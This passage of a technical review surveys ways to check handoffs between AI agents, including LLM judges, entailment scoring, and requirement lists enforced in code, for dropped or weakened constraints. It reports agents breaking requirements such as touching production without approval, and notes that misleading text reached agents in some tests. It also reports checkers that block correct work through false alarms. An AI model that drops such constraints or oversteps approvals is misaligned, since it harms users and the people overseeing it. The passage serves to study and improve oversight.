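On FORTRESS, the judges did no better than chance on reversed texts. But a judge that disagreed with the label before the edit also counts as wrong here. On HarmBench, the judges matched the label for only 68% of unchanged texts, so we can infer little about their sensitivity to changed meaning from their 63% on reversed texts.

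The harness also edits transcripts of agents at work, so this test is closer to checking a handoff between agents than the other sensitivity tests are. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, one model planned the edits and another rewrote individual messages so that the transcript broke the grading criteria. People then corrected 14 of the 16 edited transcripts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11.

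With so few transcripts, this is weak evidence that Opus is a worse judge than the others. The 95% intervals run from about 44% to 86% for Opus and from 64% to 97% for the others. The result is better evidence that judges can find a violation in a long record of agent behaviour. When Dev and colleagues instead edited 16 transcripts to make them satisfy the criteria, three of the judges each accepted 15, and Gemini accepted 12.

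### Why a gap is hard to find

Unlike a planted violation, a dropped constraint leaves nothing in the text for the judge to find. Omission was the most common loss in the agent experiments, so this difference matters more for handoffs than the judges' average performance.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of the problem. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave a model both versions and asked it to list the missing lines. A short program could do this without error. The scores below are F1, in percent, and a star marks models that reasoned before answering.

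| Model | Average | Code changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash* | 71 | 31 | 95 | 87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 70 | 40 | 96 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 36 | 91 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 36 | 58 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 39 | 48 | 38 |

The same kind of model finds added lines easily. When the team inserted sentences from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for checking handoffs, because an agent may drop a single condition and keep everything else.

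Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of a text. For each token, the model computes a query and compares it with a key for every token available to it. Tokens whose keys match the query contribute most to what the model computes next. An inserted line has keys that a query can match, but a deleted line has none because its tokens are absent from the shortened text.

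To test this, the team put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the marker also shows the model how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier whatever the cause. The deleted line also still has keys in the original text, so a model could in principle check each original line for a counterpart.

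Reasoning may help models with this kind of task. It raised Gemini's average score by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but the models often generated several times as many tokens as the document contained.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show whether current models still fail at AbsenceBench. A model that solved it could still judge handoffs poorly, because a brief rewords the request and may omit parts of it on purpose. More recent evidence on that harder task comes from medicine.

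### Omissions in clinical notes

AI scribes draft clinical notes from consultation transcripts. Like a handoff between agents, a note condenses a long conversation for a reader who wasn't there, and leaving out an allergy can do as much harm as leaving a prohibition out of a handoff. Developers often use an LLM judge to compare the note with the transcript.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They first made sure that each original note contained every fact on an audited list drawn from the transcript. Then they removed one fact from each of 293 notes and added or altered content in 202. They ran the judge, a GPT model with reasoning switched off, in eight designs that differed in whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the answer was a verdict or a score, and whether the judge answered once or eight times.

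The main measure is the share of pairs in which the damaged note scores lower than the intact version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The worst design on omissions, which asked for a yes or no on whether the transcript supported the note, scored exactly 0.50. It was not instructed to look for missing facts, but that instruction made only a modest difference.

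In practice, a judge has to check a note without an intact version to compare it with. When judges saw one note at a time, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes. The most sensitive yes-or-no design flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission and 32.1% of intact notes. Neither design is reliable enough to justify stopping an agent when it flags a note.

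A second judge, from the Gemini family, also detected added or altered content better than omissions. In the two designs tested, it scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But in the better design, it flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the intact ones. Its interface does not allow reasoning to be switched off, so the improvement over the first judge may come from the reasoning, the model or both.

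Unlike the LLM judges, people do not seem to miss omissions more often than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of each. That study used a different task and different texts, so it shows only that missing omissions more often than errors is not inevitable.

The best design also scored lower when more of the fact survived. It scored 0.69 when the fact was gone entirely, 0.61 when a fragment remained and 0.53 when the note still stated it under another heading. It is debatable whether the last case is an omission, since a careful reader could still find the fact. But a prohibition that survives in a handoff only as background may no longer stop anyone from acting. In the study by Sun, Wang and colleagues, for example, executors acted on damaged handoffs that still named the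 missing approval.

### Remedies that failed

The obvious remedies changed the judge's results without making it a usable detector of omissions:

- Telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised the paired score on omissions by 0.05 on average, but false alarms rose along with hits.
- Asking for a score instead of a verdict added another 0.05 and made the judge quieter, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms.
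- Asking eight times and combining the answers added 0.04.
- Deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" from a prompt in commercial use did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the hit rate from 16.4% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%.

The last result is the best of these, but 12.1% is still a high rate of false alarms for so few hits.

The team also tried GEPA, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select prompts, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

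### Listing the facts first

In the method that did help, one model call extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and another decides for each fact whether the note contains it. The judge therefore looks for specific facts instead of answering the open question "Is anything missing?" On the 47 consultations held back from the prompt search, this method had a paired score for omissions of 0.786, compared with 0.570 for a plain judge.

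The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues put the facts into the plain judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, the result was 0.634. The rest of the improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Extra reasoning raised the plain judge's score to 0.670, and reasoning and the list together raised it to 0.699, still well below 0.786.

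An overall score hides omissions for the same reason that averaging hides a changed word. With about 38 facts per consultation, losing one lowers the share of facts present by less than 3 percentage points, and that share varies by more than this among intact notes. The team therefore flagged a note if any fact graded critical was absent, instead of using an average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, this rule caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% using the same verdicts.

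GEPA had produced a similar prompt, which told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The judge could not do this during the search because it had no room to reason. When the researchers ran the same prompt with reasoning, it detected more omissions than any other usable method. The figures below cover the full set of notes.

| Method | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, added or altered content | Omissions caught | False alarms |
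|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate list, flag any missing critical fact | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts first, with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If a fifth of handoffs had lost a constraint and these rates carried over, about 60% of the single prompt's alarms would be correct. The figure for the best of the eight designs would be 24%, hardly better than the 20% expected from stopping handoffs at random. For the separate list it would be about 70%, and its alarms also identify the missing fact, whereas the single prompt returns only a number. However, the separate list would miss three quarters of the losses. The single prompt costs about five cents per note, and the separate list costs about ten times as much when each consultation produces one note.

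The separate list checks only whether the source's facts are in the note, so it is poor at detecting content that the source does not support. A handoff that adds "Dana has approved production" could still pass if it contained every item on the list. A complete check would also have to test whether the source supports the note's claims, as a two-way entailment check does.

One objection to this result is that the test favors the list method, because the researchers also built the test by listing facts from the transcript. They partly answer this with a simpler recipe that has its own prompts and uses a different model to extract the facts, which reached 0.801 on the same held-out pairs. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the list method and the best plain judge disagreed, without revealing which method gave which verdict. The physician sided with the list method every time but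 was also one of the paper's authors.

The notes are probably harder to check than many requests, since a consultation contains dozens of facts and the request about Dana contains only a few requirements. Agents that compact a long history face a task closer to the clinical one. They would first have to identify the constraints among thousands of words, and the check would then miss any constraint they failed to list.

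### Order, length and repeated runs

The known biases of LLM judges matter less here than in a contest between two chatbots. Position bias, a preference for the answer in a certain place, affects a judge that chooses between candidates, but a judge that compares a request with a handoff makes no such choice. A developer choosing between two handoffs can run the comparison twice with the order swapped, as Doddapaneni and colleagues did. Where the instructions appear can also matter. On a set of shortened poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 fell from 79% to 66% when the task description came after the texts instead of before them.

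Length bias is a greater concern, because a judge that favours longer texts would favour padded briefs over short, accurate ones. In the experiment on scientific claims, longer sentences got slightly better grades, with a correlation of at most 0.11. That test used single sentences, so the effect on whole handoffs could be larger.

Self-preference means that a judge rates text from its own model too highly. This can happen in a pipeline where one model both writes and checks the handoffs. If that model treated a condition as unimportant when writing a handoff, it may also do so when checking it.

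In the clinical study, repeated runs of the eight designs gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. A majority vote across runs can reduce the remaining variation, but it cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time. On the edited agent transcripts, the best combination of three judges was right in 90.6% of cases, the same as the best single judge.

### Narrow questions

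Judges are much more reliable when the evidence is in the text and the question is specific. The best of the eight clinical designs caught 51.3% of the errors that physicians labelled in medical texts, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. All of those errors were substitutions, such as a wrong diagnosis. A changed number or approver in a handoff is also a substitution, so an open question may be enough to catch it.

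*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement between an LLM judge and people. The team put questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" to eight models and used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether each model had repeated its answer to the same question without the negation. Luna agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 100 of 102 cases. Across all three kinds of judgement it made about the answers, agreement was 96% and Cohen's kappa was 0.92.

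However, comparing "Madrid" with "Paris" is easy, and the judge hardly needs to understand the negation to do it. When the team built the test, Luna had the harder task of deciding whether "not" or "never" applied to the whole question or only to part of it. It agreed with the human majority in 84.6% of cases and was stricter than the annotators, especially about "never". The annotators also found the task hard, and all three gave the same answer in only 77% of cases. Kappa for that round of checks, which also covered grammar and ambiguity, was 0.33, partly because nearly all the questions were acceptable.

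Evidence from real handoffs is consistent with this. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used a judge that only had to decide whether one known approval requirement had survived, and it found 83% of the losses that people had found. The best usable method reached only 36.9% in the clinical study, where the judge was not told which fact might be missing. The tasks also differ in other ways, but telling a judge what to look for gives it an obvious advantage.

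Luna's answers show why the form of the question matters. When Yoon and colleagues gave it the negated questions, it repeated its original answer in 52% of the cases where that answer had been correct. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%. Such questions are unusual, and a model may treat the "not" as a typo. Still, a check that asks a judge to work out what a handoff permits depends on reasoning from a negation, which is the less reliable skill. If the judge instead sees the prohibition next to the handoff and is asked whether the handoff still contains it, it mainly has to compare the two.

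## Checking each requirement separately

A handoff check can list the requirements in the user's request and test each one against the handoff. As with the lists of clinical facts, this gives a verdict on each requirement instead of one overall score.

### The steps on the request about Dana

The check begins by extracting the requirements. The request about Dana and the backups contains four.

| Item | Requirement |
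|---|---|
| Old backups | Delete staging backups older than 30 days |
| Newer backups | Keep all other staging backups |
| Production | Do not touch production without approval |
| Approver | Only Dana can give that approval |

The requirement about newer backups isn't in the request. It depends on the convention that an agent may delete only what somebody told it to delete, and that convention also applies to the handoff.

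For each requirement, the check looks for the passage in the handoff on the same subject and tests whether the requirement still holds there with the same force. It then reports the verdict and the passage, for example that the production requirement now reads "try not to touch production". A developer can act on that more easily than on a similarity score of 0.93.

The test has to check whether each requirement is still binding, because Sun and colleagues found that a requirement can stay visible in a handoff without restricting the next agent. Wang, Goyal and colleagues instruct their judge to mark an item as weakened if the original was a specific prohibition and the handoff says "use discretion", and as absent if the handoff contradicts the original.

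### The direction of the test

Checking whether the handoff follows from the request catches additions and contradictions, while checking whether each requirement follows from the handoff catches omissions and weakened obligations. The table shows what a perfect test would report in each direction. One version in the table leaves out production, because agents lose whole constraints more often than they alter them.

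| Version | Does the handoff follow from the request? | Items that no longer follow from the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | Yes | None |
| Production left out | Yes | Production, approver |
| Obligation weakened | Yes | Production |
| Negation dropped | No | Production, approver |
| Age limit omitted | No | Newer backups |
| Number changed to 3 | No | Newer backups |
| Approver changed to Priya | No | Approver |

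Checking each requirement separately catches all six damaged versions, but only because the list includes a requirement about newer backups. Without it, the version missing the age limit and the version with the changed number would both pass, because both still cover the old backups.

Checking each requirement can't detect additions, such as the sentence "Dana has approved production". Only checking that sentence against the request reveals that it is unsupported.

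Checks in each direction also raise their own false alarms, because a good brief may add file names and leave out what the next agent doesn't need. A list that records which agents each requirement applies to would avoid the false alarms about omissions.

Researchers who evaluate summaries also treat the two directions as separate tasks. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) splits a summary into K small facts and has a model check each one against the conversation:

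faithfulness = (number of facts that the conversation supports) / K

This score ignores everything the summary leaves out, so the study matches a list of key facts as a separate task.

### Entailment, sentence by sentence

Most methods for testing an item come from research on whether summaries are faithful to their sources. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, run an entailment model on every pair of a document sentence dᵢ and a summary sentence sⱼ. If E(dᵢ, sⱼ) is the probability that dᵢ entails sⱼ, the simpler of their two versions keeps the best value for each of the N summary sentences and takes the average:

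score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(dᵢ, sⱼ)

In their example, the best values for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The score is their average, 0.67, and the low third value shows which sentence is unsupported. When the same model read the whole document and the whole summary at once, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the summary followed from the document. Earlier researchers had used entailment models on whole texts and reached an accuracy of only 52%. The entailment model in Frias's audit also judged whole texts, which may partly explain why it did little better than chance on the separately written set.

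Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 0.985. No part of the formula refers to document sentences that the summary ignores, so a summary consisting of one accurate sentence can score close to 1. To find omissions, a handoff check has to swap the roles, with the requirements rⱼ in place of the summary sentences and the handoff's sentences hᵢ in place of the document. It should also take the lowest value instead of the average, because one lost prohibition is enough to cause harm:

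coverage = minⱼ maxᵢ E(hᵢ, rⱼ)

AlignScore works much the same way but uses a model trained on seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and scores each sentence of the new text against every chunk. It then averages each sentence's highest score.

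*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a 770-million-parameter model that matched GPT-4 at checking claims against documents, at 1/400 of the cost. Part of its training data resembles a damaged handoff. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact of a claim depended on two sentences, then wrote new versions that left out one of those sentences, so the claim was no longer supported. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) still uses SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck to evaluate generated abstracts of biomedical papers.

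MiniCheck labels a claim "unsupported" both when the document contradicts it and when the document doesn't mention it. A handoff check built on it would therefore give the same result whether a prohibition was missing or had been turned into an order. An entailment model with three outputs could distinguish these cases by labeling the missing prohibition "neutral" and the reversed one "contradiction".

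### Questions answered from both texts

Another way to test an item is to turn it into a question, answer the question from each text and compare the answers. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, automated this for summaries. One model picks out nouns and names and writes a question for each, and another model answers the questions or declares them unanswerable. Precision uses questions written from the summary:

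precision = average word overlap between the source's answer and the summary's answer

Recall uses questions written from the source, each with a weight W for its importance:

recall = Σ W × (1 − P(unanswerable from the summary)) / Σ W

The two measures detect different faults. On summaries of news articles, precision alone correlated at 0.47 with human ratings of consistency and 0.22 with ratings of relevance. Recall alone correlated at 0.31 with consistency and 0.38 with relevance.

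Recall measures only whether the summary gives an answer. If a handoff replaces Dana with Priya, the question "Who has to approve changes to production?" is still answerable, so recall doesn't fall. Precision does fall, because "Priya" and "Dana" have no words in common. Neither measure is likely to detect a dropped "not", because the expected answers are only nouns and names. A model can answer "production" from either "do not touch production" or "do touch production".

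The weights could also understate the importance of prohibitions, because Scialom and colleagues trained them on which questions news summaries usually answer. A developer can avoid both problems by writing questions from a list of requirements, such as "May the agent touch production without approval?", and comparing the actual answers.

### How accurate current checkers are

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark usually used to test such checkers. The task is to judge whether a given document logically supports a statement (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reported in *GauntletScore* that the best single model on the leaderboard in November 2026 had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, averaged over 11 datasets. Their own system, which they sell, combines three commercial models and also reached 79.5%.

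The table shows their results on a sample of 2,992 claims. The last column applies the acceptance rates to a faithful handoff with four requirements, assuming the errors are independent.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | At least one false alarm in four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 36% |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 37% |
| Model C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 60% |
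| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 54% |

The more requirements a checker tests, the more likely it is to flag a faithful handoff by mistake. To keep false alarms to 5% of faithful handoffs with four requirements, it would have to accept 98.7% of the preserved requirements. Handoffs may be easier to check than the benchmark's claims, some of which come from specialist questions that are hard for every system. But short text alone doesn't help much. The combined system scored 81.0% on documents under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more.

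Confident agreement between models can settle some items. When models A and B were both highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but such cases made up only a fifth of the claims.

Checking a text in parts helps most when the text is long and contains one wrong detail. Of 57 unsupported news summaries, model A, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 21, and the combined system caught 33. AI agents reviewed the 15 summaries that the combined system got right and model A got wrong, and judged that eight depended on reading one sentence at a time. On single sentences from Wikipedia, the combined system was too strict. It accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for model A, and often rejected fair paraphrases. *MiniCheck* found that splitting sentences into smaller facts wasn't necessary for good accuracy.

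### Rules executed in code

Code can test an item if the requirement and the agent's decision both consist of definite values. The production item could become

if touches_production = 1, then approved_by_dana = 1

Such a rule gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't work well on prose. Hobbs and Hinson's system includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims were about 3.5 times as common, so the rule was no more likely to reject an unsupported claim than a supported one. A similar rule could reject a handoff that rewords "30 days" as "a month".

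Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested rules under better conditions in *Signed but Not Safe*, their November 2026 study of requirement manifests. In their pipeline, the orchestrator lists each requirement as an exact quote from the request together with a rule. Code discards any item whose quote doesn't occur in the request, and later tests the merger's final decision, rather than the wording of the handoff, against every remaining rule. If the decision fails a rule, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the corrected decision also fails, the system refuses to act.

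The researchers gave the same manifests and decisions to an LLM checker, whose verdicts had no effect. In runs with Qwen3-8B where misleading text had reached the agents, 61 decisions violated a requirement. The code caught 78.7% of them and the LLM checker caught 59.0%. The paper reports false alarms only as a difference, measured on correct decisions in runs where no misleading text had reached the agents. The table converts the differences into counts.

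| Model | Violations caught by code, compared with the LLM checker | False alarms by code, compared with the LLM checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 more, of 61 | 12 fewer, of 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Same number, of 4 | 1 more, of 24 |
| gemma-4-12b | 2 more, of 11 | Same number, of 24 |

For Qwen3-8B, the LLM checker must have raised a false alarm on at least 43% of the correct decisions. The other models show no such gap, so the result is stronger evidence about one small model than about LLM checkers in general. Chen and colleagues didn't test a stronger checker or a different prompt, and either might narrow the gap.

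A second comparison let each check stop a decision. The figures come from 48 tasks with Qwen3-8B and no interference.

| Handoff and check | Correct decision | Violation | Refused to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured list, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Structured list, LLM checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Manifest, checked by code | 43.8% | 14.6% | 39.6% |
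| Manifest from the answer key, checked by code | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Both kinds of check prevented most violations, largely through refusals to act. Checking the manifest in code didn't lead to a higher share of correct decisions than using an unchecked list.

### Cost and false blocks

Code takes much less time and compute to run than an LLM judge. *StateMirror* (2026), which checks the tool calls of coding agents, reports that its deterministic check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens, while LLM judges took between 14.5 and 17.7 seconds for each action.

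*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme comparison. Its system protects messages from alteration in transit by sending copies over several routes and accepting a message only if the fingerprints from most routes match. This used no extra tokens, while an LLM judge raised token use to 35 times the baseline. In separate tests on three benchmarks, the judge blocked 10.2%, 40.9% and 44.2% of harmless outputs from agents built with the CAMEL framework, but none from agents built with AutoGen. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's false-alarm rate in one system will hold in another.

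Neither figure applies directly to handoff checks. In the study by Chen and colleagues, adding an LLM checker raised token use by only about half. *MIRROR* compares bytes without interpreting the message, so it would still deliver a summary that had lost a prohibition. A byte comparison is useful only for text that must stay identical, such as constraints the first agent copied word for word.

Rules also miss faults that nobody wrote a rule for. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a set of rules raised no false alarms on clean agent runs but missed every case where an agent used the wrong tool. An LLM judge with 14 billion parameters caught all of these cases, also without false alarms. One with 8 billion parameters caught them all too, but flagged every clean run. *AgentTrust* (2026) found that fixed rules were right 48.1% of the time, and LLM judges about 84%, when violations depended mainly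 on intent.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives an example of a requirement that needs both code and judgment. A firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the two dates, so using a model for that would be wasteful. But deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment, and code that only looks for a mention of a conflict would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed. Likewise, in the request about Dana, code can look up whether Dana's approval is on record, but someone has to decide whether reading a log file counts as touching production.

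### Errors in the list

A wrong list makes every later test unreliable. When Chen and colleagues gave the verifier manifests written from the answer key, it let no violation through, with or without interference. The remaining errors with Qwen3-8B therefore came from extraction. The manifests Qwen3-8B extracted contained 85.1% of the true requirements, and 70.4% of their items were correct.

Most of the wrong items had genuine quotes from the request. Code discarded only three of the 149 extracted items because their quotes weren't in the request. But 54 of the 139 items that passed were preferences that the model had listed as mandatory, and enforcing a preference can block a correct decision.

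The manifest may have done more harm than good for models that already rarely broke a requirement. Without interference, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 1 of 36 tasks with a structured list and no check, and in 4 with a manifest. For gemma-4-12b, the counts were 3 and 6. The differences are small, and Chen and colleagues didn't test them for significance. They attribute gpt-oss-20b's violations to the verifier enforcing rules that the model had extracted incorrectly. In 8 of the 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest.

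Wang, Goyal and colleagues inverted all the permissions in one test and also tried smaller error rates. With 5% of the permissions wrong, their two main models disclosed a sensitive detail in 2 and 3 of 48 cases. With 30% wrong, they did so in 11 and 15 cases and completed fewer tasks. A list with a few errors was still much better than no list.

Checking the list itself can catch some extraction errors. Chen and colleagues tested a program that finds sentences containing words such as "must", "only" or "never" and refuses to continue if no valid item covers them. On ordinary requests, it reduced violations to zero for two models and from 11.1% to 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b. But it refused 45.8% of the requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b. Of the 22 refusals with Qwen3-8B, 7 prevented a violation, 4 blocked a correct decision and 11 made no difference because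 the system would have stopped or failed anyway.

These conditions are favorable because one generator wrote all the requests and the researchers knew its phrasing. The program's word list doesn't contain "do not". For the request about Dana, the program would reject an item that quotes the prohibition, because the quote contains none of the listed words. The program also wouldn't detect it if the model left the prohibition out.

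For high-stakes tasks, Chen and colleagues recommend having the user confirm the list or comparing it item by item with a second extraction, but they didn't test either method. A user can read four short requirements much faster than a full handoff.

### Requirements that are hard to list

A user rarely writes down everything that matters. Someone who asks an agent to delete old staging backups probably assumes it will keep at least one, even if all of them are more than 30 days old. This unstated requirement is hard to add if every requirement needs an exact quote from the request. Without that rule, a model could infer the requirement, but it could also invent requirements the user never had.

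Chen and colleagues' synthetic tasks avoid this difficulty. Each task has two requirements and three settings with a few permitted values, and code can express all of them. Long histories full of corrections and half-stated wishes will be harder to turn into a list of requirements.

Asking agents to write structured handoffs doesn't solve the problem either. Wang, Goyal and colleagues compared free text with a schema that has separate fields for facts, markers and context. The table shows the average survival of markers when handoffs had no word limit.

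| Model | Free text | Schema with typed fields | Template with fixed sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The schema preserved fewer markers than free text for two of the three models, although it made their handoffs two to three times as long. The simpler template did at least as well as free text for all three. A field for constraints gives a program a fixed place to look, but the model still has to fill it in correctly.
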